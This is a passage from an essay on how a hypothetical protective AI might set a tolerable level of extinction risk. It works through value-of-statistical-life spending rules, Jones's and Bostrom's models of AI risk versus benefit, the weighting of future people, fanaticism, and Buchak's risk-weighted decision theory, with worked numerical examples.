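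Shulman and Thornley were criticising only the best-known longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They accept that other arguments do not overshoot, but say that a government cannot use these to work out how large a reduction in risk it should get for each $1 billion. This is a good reply where somebody needs a number, as a protective AI would. Ord does give a number, 1%, but it does not follow from the moral views he cites.

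The claim about democracy is weaker. Willingness to pay, unlike a vote, gives more weight to people with more money. Shulman and Thornley themselves expect calls for such spending to win little public support at first, because most people do not know how large the risks are.

### From a spending rule to a tolerated level

At a VSL of $10 million, reducing the yearly probability of extinction by one in a million is worth $80 billion, since it avoids 8,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. An AI that used this price would keep reducing the risk until the cheapest remaining one-in-a-million reduction cost more than $80 billion. Bostrom's scheme for recording everyone on Earth, at about $140 per person per year, would be worth the money if it lowered the yearly risk by 14 in a million. But a VSL doesn't measure what people would pay to keep their privacy.

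The stopping point depends on how quickly further reductions become expensive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes assumptions about this and calculates the best amount to spend. Jones, an economist at Stanford who had earlier asked what risk the benefits of AI might justify, here assumes that people will build it anyway. His starting point is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a 0.3% risk of death. The spending rule is

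s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Spending should be high if it works well, if the danger is large, or if people have a lot to lose. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly that share of GDP.

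In the full model, η and δ change as spending rises. The baseline starts with a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Half of that risk will remain whatever people do. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was then left, and so on. If people spend a share s of GDP in each of the ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10s)

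Jones finds that the best share is 15.8%, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. No amount of spending can remove 0.5 percentage points of that risk, and the other 0.17 or so remain because removing them would cost more than people think it is worth. If the same risk returned every decade, the tolerated risk would average about 1 in 1,500 per year, more than 600 times Ord's guess for all natural hazards together. The results vary with the assumptions, as a selection from Jones's table shows.

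| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

To allow for uncertainty, Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, including a starting risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. Nothing should be spent if even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth, which happens in the model when

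ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. With a starting risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3. An AI following this rule would do nothing about a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year.

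These spending figures look too high by Jones's own valuation. W is 0.6, so people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate the whole removable half of the risk. Yet in the baseline they pay 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 158% of a year's GDP, to eliminate two thirds of it. This is probably because the March 2025 version of the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the effect on the risk, but weighs only one year of that spending against the value of the lives. If all ten years count as a cost, the factor T drops out of the condition and the baseline product is 0.3. The best spending is then zero, the full 1% risk remains, and the average over the random runs would fall too.

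The case for cheap measures still holds after this correction. For the baseline, Jones assumes that it takes a year's GDP to lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower the broader risk they consider by 0.1 points for about 1.4% of one year's American GDP, so they assume that each point of risk reduction is nearly 30 times cheaper. This difference matters more than whether a life is worth $7 million or $14 million. To derive a tolerated level of risk from prices, a protective AI would first have to learn what each reduction in risk costs. A very capable AI might make many reductions far cheaper than either estimate.

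### When everybody dies at once

People who accept a dangerous job for higher pay expect the rest of the world to carry on if they die, with their families keeping the money and others finishing what they started. Extinction would end all of this, so adding up 8 billion individual prices may leave out a large part of the loss. Kent suggests testing one's own view by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so a person who answers yes probably places a high value on people who have not been born. Even a little concern for them greatly raises the value of survival, which triples in Jones's variant with one future generation no larger than the present one.

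Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, accepted in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes and familiar risks better than extinction. He argued for keeping cost-benefit analysis anyway, because there would otherwise be no disciplined way to assess the size of the loss. That seems right if the result serves as a minimum. If the value of present lives alone justified a measure, the AI would know that the measure was worthwhile. A measure that failed this test might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

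Pricing one danger at a time can also mislead. If a safer research culture would halve the chance of a pathogen escaping, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an escape ended in disaster, either alone would remove half of the original risk. Together they would remove three quarters, so the second measure would remove only half as much risk as it would by itself. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that the value of averting one danger also depends on whether unrelated dangers are averted. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a society that has dealt with climate change faces less danger overall and becomes somewhat less willing to pay for defence against asteroids, although the asteroids are as threatening as before. An AI would therefore have to compare packages of measures rather than approve every project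 that passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

The date of a catastrophe affects its price even more. Over ten years, the 7% discount rate roughly halved the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package. Over a century, it would divide the benefit by almost 870, reducing $1.27 trillion to about $1.5 billion. At 3%, the US health department's other rate, the benefit would be $66 billion. The department also expects the VSL to grow by about 1.1% per year as incomes rise, but this offsets only part of the discount. An AI that used the 7% rate would do almost nothing now about a danger a hundred years away.

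The risk of extinction can itself raise the discount rate, because people care less about benefits they may not live to enjoy. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that people who care about their descendants can partly set aside the risk of their own deaths, because their children will enjoy the benefits they miss. They can't set aside the risk of extinction in this way, because it would leave no children to benefit. In a population of constant size, with no other reason for impatience, people multiply the value of a benefit by 1 − M for each year they wait, where M is the yearly risk of extinction they believe in. The higher they believe the risk is, the less they care about the future and the less they will invest in making it safer.

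The effect is small at the levels of risk that a cautious AI might tolerate. A benefit a century away keeps 99% of its value if M is 1 in 10,000, but only 37% if M is 1%. The paradox is therefore serious mainly in a world that is already very dangerous. Growiec and Prettner also allow one exception. If people believed a measure would work, and trusted the AI to deliver it, they could approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Success would then make people more patient, and could raise the value of other long-term projects while Martin and Pindyck's effect was lowering it.

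### The price of the medical programme

At a VSL of $10 million, the medical programme's 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone costs each outsider $1 per year. Over 8 billion people this comes to $8 billion, while the 2,000 lives the programme saves are worth $20 billion. The expected deaths of 1,000 volunteers would add $10 billion to the cost. An economist might leave these deaths out, because the volunteers have presumably decided that the risk is worth it, but the programme's benefits exceed its costs by $2 billion even with them included.

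The VSL doesn't affect this result because there are lives on both sides. Doubling it would double both totals, and the AI could have directly compared 800 expected deaths with 2,000 lives saved. The VSL would matter if the programme produced something other than lives. If the programme only made people $5 billion richer each year, the AI would forbid it at a VSL of $10 million and permit it at $5 million.

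Other assumptions reverse the verdict without any change to the programme.

| Assumption | Yearly cost of the extinction risk | Yearly value of lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million for everyone | $8 billion | $20 billion |
| One future generation also counts, as in Jones's variant | $24 billion | $20 billion |
| The true risk is 1.1 in a million, because the safety report may be flawed | $88 billion | $20 billion |
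| VSL varies with income, and all the patients live in high-income countries | $3 billion | $21 billion |
| VSL varies with income, and all the patients live in low-income countries | $3 billion | $0.7 billion |

The last two rows use the averages from Pega and colleagues. The programme saves 2,000 people in both cases, but the AI would permit it if they were rich and forbid it if they were poor. Pega and colleagues warn that anyone who uses their figures should also examine how costs and benefits fall on people with different incomes. A single worldwide price of $3.76 million would remove the discrepancy. But it would value a 1 in 10,000 cut in the risk of death at $376 per person, when people in low-income countries would pay about $36 for it. If they had to cover the cost themselves, the AI could make them buy far more safety than they wanted.

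## Weighing the risk against what is gained

The value of a statistical life is a poor guide to a gamble that might make everyone several times richer or let them live for centuries. Jones and Bostrom each study such gambles by comparing how well people can expect to fare with and without them. Both papers concern the decision to build advanced AI, which might bring enormous benefits or kill everyone. Their percentages describe acceptable risk from the AI itself, not the risk a protective AI should tolerate, but the method works for any activity that offers a large benefit at some risk of extinction. The acceptable risk depends heavily on what counts as a benefit and whose lives count.

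### More wealth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that people can switch on a powerful AI and choose when to switch it off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. When people switch it off, growth stops and the survivors keep what they have gained for ever. They should let it run until

v(c) = g ÷ δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of running the AI makes everyone richer by g, but it also brings a chance δ of losing lives that are worth v(c) times what people consume. The extra year is worthwhile as long as g is greater than δ × v(c). The size of the population cancels out, because everyone who might die also stands to get richer. Future generations cancel out too, since they would inherit the wealth.

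Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% per year, g ÷ δ is 10, and people should run the AI until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2% per year, g ÷ δ is 5, and they should stop at once because v(c) is already higher than that.

How long v(c) takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly marginal utility diminishes, which Jones sets with a number γ, the curvature, in a standard formula. With a curvature of 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's good. The value of life then rises slowly, and v(c) reaches 10 only after consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 1 in 3. With a curvature of 2, v(c) equals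 7c − 1, where c is now a multiple of today's consumption, and it reaches 10 when c is 11/7, after only 4.5 years.

| Yearly risk | Curvature γ | Consumption at the end | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | today's | 0 | 0% |

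If the curvature of utility is above 1, there is a ciling on how good wealth can make a life. On Jones's scale, with a curvature of 2, an average American life today scores 6 and a life of infinite consumption scores 7. Someone whose consumption would otherwise stay the same should therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death in exchange for infinite consumption. Log utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, a result that Jones finds unappealing. Growiec and Prettner similarly conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner acting for humanity with a realistic aversion to risk would often prefer not to build such an AI at all, unless utility has no upper bound.

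Poorer people have more to gain. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v(c) of 2.5 and would want to run the AI even at a risk of 2% per year.

A protective AI could use the rule in reverse to find the largest risk it should tolerate for a given gain. If a year of some activity would make everyone permanently richer by a share g, the activity is worth an extinction risk of up to g ÷ v(c). At today's American value of 6, a permanent gain of 0.1% would justify a risk of about 1 in 6,000. If people were twice as rich, v(c) would be 13 and the same percentage gain would justify a risk of only 1 in 13,000. An AI that followed this rule would have to tolerate less risk for the same percentage gain as people grew richer.

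### Longer lives

Jones then supposes that the AI also improves medicine and halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% per year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In this version, the danger comes only once, when people switch the AI on. Without the AI, consumption would grow by 2% per year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| What the AI does for consumption | Curvature γ | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
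|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth per year | 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 10% growth per year | 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 10% growth per year | 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. Jones explains that longer life and existential risk are "in the same units". Both change the chance of being alive, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other even though the value of extra wealth has a ceiling. The model discounts the future at 1% per year on top of the death rate. A life at a constant standard of living is therefore worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 good years, when the death rate is 1%, and halving that rate to 0.5% raises the value to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. People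 could accept a 25% chance of losing the longer life and still break even, before counting any extra wealth.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from longer life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people already die every day. The paper takes a person-affecting view and considers only people who are alive now. On average they have about 40 years left. Superintelligent medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the AI would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

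(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, which holds for any x below 33%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

These limits assume that a person's thousandth year is worth as much to them as their fortieth. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He therefore counts each extra year for less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, instead of 35 times, which lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%.

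A ceiling on the value of long life would make much more difference. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which living far beyond 70 hardly makes a person better off, and agrees that it would justify a significantly later launch. He rejects the view because people may hold it only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. His suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has lived for 1,400 years in good health, so a protective AI would have no direct evidence of what the later centuries are worth.

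### When waiting stops paying

People rarely have to choose between now and never. If they wait, research may make the AI safer, but some of them will die before the launch. In Bostrom's model with no discounting, people now alive do best if they wait until the risk has fallen to

x = (m − n) ÷ (m + f)

Here m is the death rate before the launch, 1 in 40 per year, n is the rate afterwards, 1 in 1,400 per year, and f is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research reduces the risk by 10% per year, they should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If it reduces the risk by 50% per year, they should wait until the risk is about 3%, which takes less than four years even from a starting risk of 50%. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

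Other assumptions make the date earlier or later. The waiting times below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for research that reduces the risk by 10% per year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, and life afterwards is twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years |
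| As above, with diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting has a larger effect when research makes no progress. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%. But discounting can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be far better, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

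Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios it is best to develop the AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. If other advances had already cut the death rate, fewer people would die during the pause, so it could be longer. A protective AI might be able to extend lives by safe means first, which would make any gamble less urgent.

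Binder's model of 2021, which Bostrom summarises, considers the survival of humanity and leaves out individual deaths. Waiting stops paying when the chance of success is growing, in proportion, no faster than the background risk of extinction per year. Write b for that background risk. If research reduces the launch risk x at a rate f, the chance of success 1 − x grows at a proportional rate of f × x ÷ (1 − x). Setting this equal to b gives

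x = b ÷ (b + f)

If the background risk is 1 in 1,000 per year and research cuts the launch risk by 10% per year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. If the background risk is only 1 in a million per year, Ord's guess for natural hazards, it should wait until the launch risk is about 1 in 100,000. Reaching that level from a launch risk of 10% would take almost 90 years.

This is nearly the same formula as Bostrom's, since n is tiny. The main difference is that Bostrom uses the rate at which individuals die, 2.5% per year, while Binder uses the rate at which humanity might go extinct. That is why Bostrom's calculation recommends launching at a risk of 19% and Binder's at 1% or far less. During Binder's 90 years, almost everyone alive at the start would die of other causes.

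### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out what people want. He suspects that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

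Readers on the forum LessWrong raised similar objections in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years misses this. He added that in the comparison with surgery, a planner seems to decide instead of the patient. Another reader applied the argument to earlier generations, who were also all going to die. By that reasoning, they should have staked everything on any slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now.

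A third reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the share of people who die. Under the simple model, a launch would then be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97% of humanity, provided the other 3% gained very long lives. Most people would presumably find this abhorrent. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think it better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants. Jones acknowledges the same weakness in his own model, in which the death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people see extinction as worse, which could justify lower limits.

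Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, on the given assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores who gains and who loses, and the diminishing value of extra years. The paper also states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view. He defends studying one moral view at a time, and his earlier papers explored what follows from giving full weight to future generations.

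This is a fair defence of the paper, but a protective AI would have to act on some combination of views, and even a little concern for the future greatly changes the result. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, people who cared only about their own life expectancy would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. Those willing to give up a tenth of it could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

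### Counting people who do not yet exist

On a person-affecting view, extinction does not harm the people it prevents from existing, because they never exist to be harmed. On the opposing view, the loss of all those possible future lives counts too. Whether the medical research programme is a net gain or a net loss depends on which view is used.

If only people alive today count, the 2,000 lives saved each year slightly outnumber the expected deaths among volunteers and from the accident:

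2,000 − 1,000 − 800 = +200

If F future people also count, the 1 in 10 million chance of extinction costs a further F ÷ 10 million lives. With F at 2 billion, this is 200 lives, and the advantage is gone:

2,000 − 1,000 − 800 − 200 = 0

The AI should forbid the programme if more than two billion people are still to come. That threshold is only a quarter of the present population. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, collects estimates of the number of future people, and even the lowest is ten times larger than the threshold.

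| Future people counted | Basis of the estimate | Balance of lives per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Person-affecting view | +200 |
| 2 billion | Break-even point | 0 |
| 20 billion | Birth rates settle well below replacement | −1,800 |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion lives per century, with a 1% risk of extinction per century | about −100,000 |
| 10 million billion | 1 billion people on Earth for a billion years | about −1 billion |

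This calculation assumes that each year's research benefits only people alive now. If the findings kept saving lives forever, future people would share the benefit as well as the risk. At 10 billion lives per century, 100 million people would be born each year, and a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would prevent 10 of those births per year on average. A year of research that saved more than 10 lives in every later year would therefore benefit future people on balance, if saving a life counts the same as allowing a new one.

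Jones found the same pattern. If the AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk, which falls to zero when the future is not discounted. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that fewer deaths make the population grow. But in a simpler case, where the number of births each year stays the same and lifespans double, people who gave all generations equal weight would still accept a risk of up to 50%. Concern for future people therefore weighs most heavily against gambles whose benefits they would not share.

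The largest estimates of the future have another weakness. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if 10 million billion people could still live, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that removing one danger does not deliver this future, because humanity would still have to survive all the others. If the background risk is r per century, and stays there, the expected number of further centuries is

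(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, which is close to some prominent estimates for this century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. With a billion lives per century, the future contains 4 billion expected lives instead of 10 million billion. The medical programme would still fail the test, but narrowly, with a balance of −200. At a background risk of 1 in 3 per century, the programme would break even, and above that the AI should permit it.

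Thorstad applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes, which was supposed to cut that part of the risk by 1%. Its proponents had calculated a cost of between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life saved, using the most favourable of three estimates of the danger. Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% per century and a benefit that lasts only for the present century, and gets a cost of $250 to $1,000 per year of life saved. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

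People who argue that humanity is in great danger usually want to show that reducing the danger is urgent. Thorstad points out that, without a further assumption, a high level of risk weakens their case, because a future that other dangers will probably cut short is worth less to protect. They usually assume that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad doubts this assumption, and the whole argument for enormous benefits may depend on it.

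A protective AI that worked would bring about such a fall, so Thorstad's objection would lose much of its force. With 10 billion lives per century and a background risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the future would contain about a trillion expected lives, and each year of the medical programme would reduce that number by 100,000. If the AI lowered the background risk to one in a million per year, each year of the programme would reduce the expected number of lives by 10 million. The programme would be no more likely to cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would take away more expected future lives because the AI had made the world safer.

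## Choosing between expected value and risk aversion

The calculations for the medical programme, in money and in lives, both assume that a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is exactly as bad as 800 certain deaths. This follows the rule of expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A risk-averse AI would give the catastrophe more weight, even if it used the same probability and put the same value on every life.

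Diminishing marginal utility can look like risk aversion. Suppose Maria and Tom can each take $45 for certain or flip a coin for $100 or nothing. The flip pays $50 on average, but both take the $45. Maria takes it because the first $45 would do her more good than the next $55. Tom gets the same good out of every dollar, so by expected value he should flip the coin. He refuses because he gives the chance of ending up with nothing more weight than its probability of one half, which makes him, unlike Maria, risk-averse in the strict sense.

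The difference matters when lives are at stake. If each life saved counts as much as the one before, Maria has no reason to prefer saving 45 people for certain to a coin flip that saves 100 or none, but Tom still has a reason to. The curvature in Jones's model describes people like Maria. According to Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality*, a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin strongly suggests that diminishing utility cannot fully explain plausible levels of caution, so real people are probably also a little like Tom.

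### The case for expected value

The traditional argument for maximising expected value is that doing so tends to give people the best results in the long run, because the average result of a gamble taken often enough will almost certainly be close to its expected value. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, discusses the philosopher Bradley Monton's reply that people live only once and make too few decisions for their luck to even out. Wilkinson answers that in moral matters the state of the world depends on countless decisions by many people, and luck can even out across them.

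For a protective AI, this argument is good for road safety but poor for extinction. Better results on other roads can offset a bad result on one. An accident that killed everybody would leave no later years in which the medical programme's losses could average out at 800 deaths a year.

Another argument applies even to a choice made only once. It starts from axioms, or rules of consistency. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another is that if two options share some part, that part should make no difference to the choice between them. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of such rules acts as if they gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest expected utility.

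Wilkinson notes that expected utility theory allows any utility function that rises with value, including one with a ceiling. The theorem therefore does not require utility to be proportional to the number of lives saved. An AI could obey all the axioms and still treat a 1 in 10 million chance of 8 billion deaths as worse than 800 certain deaths. It would have to treat the two as equally bad only if its utility function also counted every life equally.

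### Tiny chances of vast losses

If the value at stake has no limit, a tiny probability can outweigh everything else. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) cites an older and more extreme version of Bostrom's argument about future lives, which assumes that humanity could settle other galaxies. On that assumption, lowering existential risk by one in a million million million million would be better than saving 100,000 people today. Choosing the lower risk would mean letting those people die, and it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

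Philosophers call this willingness fanaticism. Russell also defines a negative form, which is more relevant to a protective AI. It holds that for any loss, however bad, and any probability, however small, there is some greater loss so bad that suffering the smaller one for certain would be better than running that chance of the greater one. An AI that accepted this might have to devote itself to preventing whichever far-fetched disaster threatened the most lives.

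Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He puts little trust in people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how reasonable steps lead to a fanatical result. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years with a 99.9% chance of working. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 99.9% × 99.9%. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only a thousandth. She dies that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10^50,000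 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Every theory must therefore do one of three things. It can recommend the whole series of trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. It can refuse some trade no matter how much the prize grows, which they call timid. Or it can deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. They think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend for losses. A timid AI would sometimes refuse to make a possible disaster vastly smaller if doing so made it very slightly more likely.

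A simple way to be timid is to ignore every probability below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each with a probability below the threshold. A more practical problem for a protective AI is that, with a threshold of one in a million, it would ignore the risk of the medical programme's accident, and would do the same for each of a thousand similar programmes.

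Another way is to put a ceiling on total value. The closer the universe already was to the ceiling, the less it would matter to save anyone now. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could be trivial because many great things happened long ago in remote galaxies. Wilkinson similarly objects to having to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today.

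Russell replies that the principle behind this complaint cannot hold in general. The principle is that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we add the same distant lives to both. He imagines a lottery W that creates 2 happy lives with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each outcome, so W is better than either. The principle then implies that running W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running X here and Y there. But Russell shows how to tie X and Y to the same coin flips so that together they always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W. One arrangement would then be better than another with identical results. Weaker versions of the principle may still support fanaticism, and Russell says he does not know whether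 fanaticism is true.

### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices in which people seem to break the axiom about shared parts. In a common version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed explains this pattern using a draw from 100 numbers.

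Whichever option people take, 89 of the 100 numbers pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. In both choices, the safer option pays $1 million on each of the other 11 numbers, while the riskier one pays $5 million on ten of them and nothing on one. Someone who disregards the 89 numbers must therefore take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

*Risk and Rationality*, a review of a book by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lists three responses to the common preferences. We can call the preferences irrational, describe the outcomes differently, or reject expected utility theory. A new description might include the disappointment of leaving with nothing after turning down a certain million. That disappointment cannot justify extra caution about extinction, because nobody would be left to feel it.

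Buchak rejects expected utility theory. Suppose a gamble has three outcomes with utilities u1, u2 and u3, from worst to best, and probabilities p1, p2 and p3. Its expected utility is

u1 + (p2 + p3) × (u2 − u1) + p3 × (u3 − u2)

The gambler is sure of at least u1, has a chance of p2 + p3 of doing better by u2 − u1, and has a chance of p3 of doing better still. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, replaces each of these chances with a function r of it, which expresses the gambler's attitude to risk:

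u1 + r(p2 + p3) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3) × (u3 − u2)

The function r must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of a benefit counts as only 25%. Under this squared function, a gamble's score equals the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse outcome.

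Thoma and Weisberg assign a utility of 0 to receiving nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. With these values, squaring the probabilities produces the common preferences.

| Option | Expected utility | Score if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.012 |
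| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The same function reverses the verdict on the medical programme. If the net gain of 1,000 lives is certain (2,000 patients saved minus 1,000 volunteers lost) and forbidding the programme scores 0, expected value again gives 1,000 − 800 = 200, so the AI permits the programme. Under Buchak's rule, the calculation is as follows.

1. The chance of avoiding the accident is 1 − 0.0000001 = 0.9999999.
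2. Squaring this gives about 0.9999998.
3. The weight left for the accident is therefore about 0.0000002, or 2 in 10 million.
4. Multiplying by 8 billion lives gives a cost of 1,600 lives.
5. The programme scores 1,000 − 1,600 = −600, and the AI forbids it.

The weight doubles because the accident is about twice as likely to happen in two plays as in one. More generally, if r(p) = p^k, a small chance of the worst outcome counts about k times as much as it does under expected value. The programme breaks even at k = 1.25, which is mild risk aversion.

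| k | People saved for certain that equal a 50% chance of saving 100 | Cost of the accident risk, in lives | Verdict on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 50 | 800 | permit |
| 1.25 | 42 | 1,000 | break-even |
| 1.5 | 35 | 1,200 | forbid |
| 2 | 25 | 1,600 | forbid |

The tolerated level of risk would fall too. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, an AI that squared the probabilities would pay up to $160 billion, instead of $80 billion, to lower the yearly risk of extinction by one in a million.

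Critics say that people who follow Buchak's rule may accept a sure loss or turn down a sure gain. She argues that no argument for expected utility as the only rational rule succeeds, and that her own rule needs strictly weaker axioms. Her rule still handles repeated choices awkwardly. Suppose a coin flip either saves 200 people or kills 100. It saves 50 on average, but under her rule with r(p) = p² it scores −25. A package of 100 separate flips scores about +4,150, because good luck on some flips will almost certainly offset bad luck on others. An AI following the rule would accept the package but refuse every flip if it judged each one alone.

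Combining the medical programme with others like it would not make it acceptable under the rule. Each programme puts the same 8 billion lives at risk, so the risks add up instead of offsetting one another. A thousand programmes would save a net million lives, but under the rule their combined risk would count as 1.6 million deaths.

Risk aversion doesn't prevent fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas point out that under Buchak's rule, a prize with utility u and probability p is worth r(p) × u, which still grows without limit as the prize grows. The problem is worse for losses, because squaring the probabilities doubles the weight of a tiny chance of a vast loss, even though it makes a tiny chance of a vast gain count for almost nothing.

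### Preparing for the worst case

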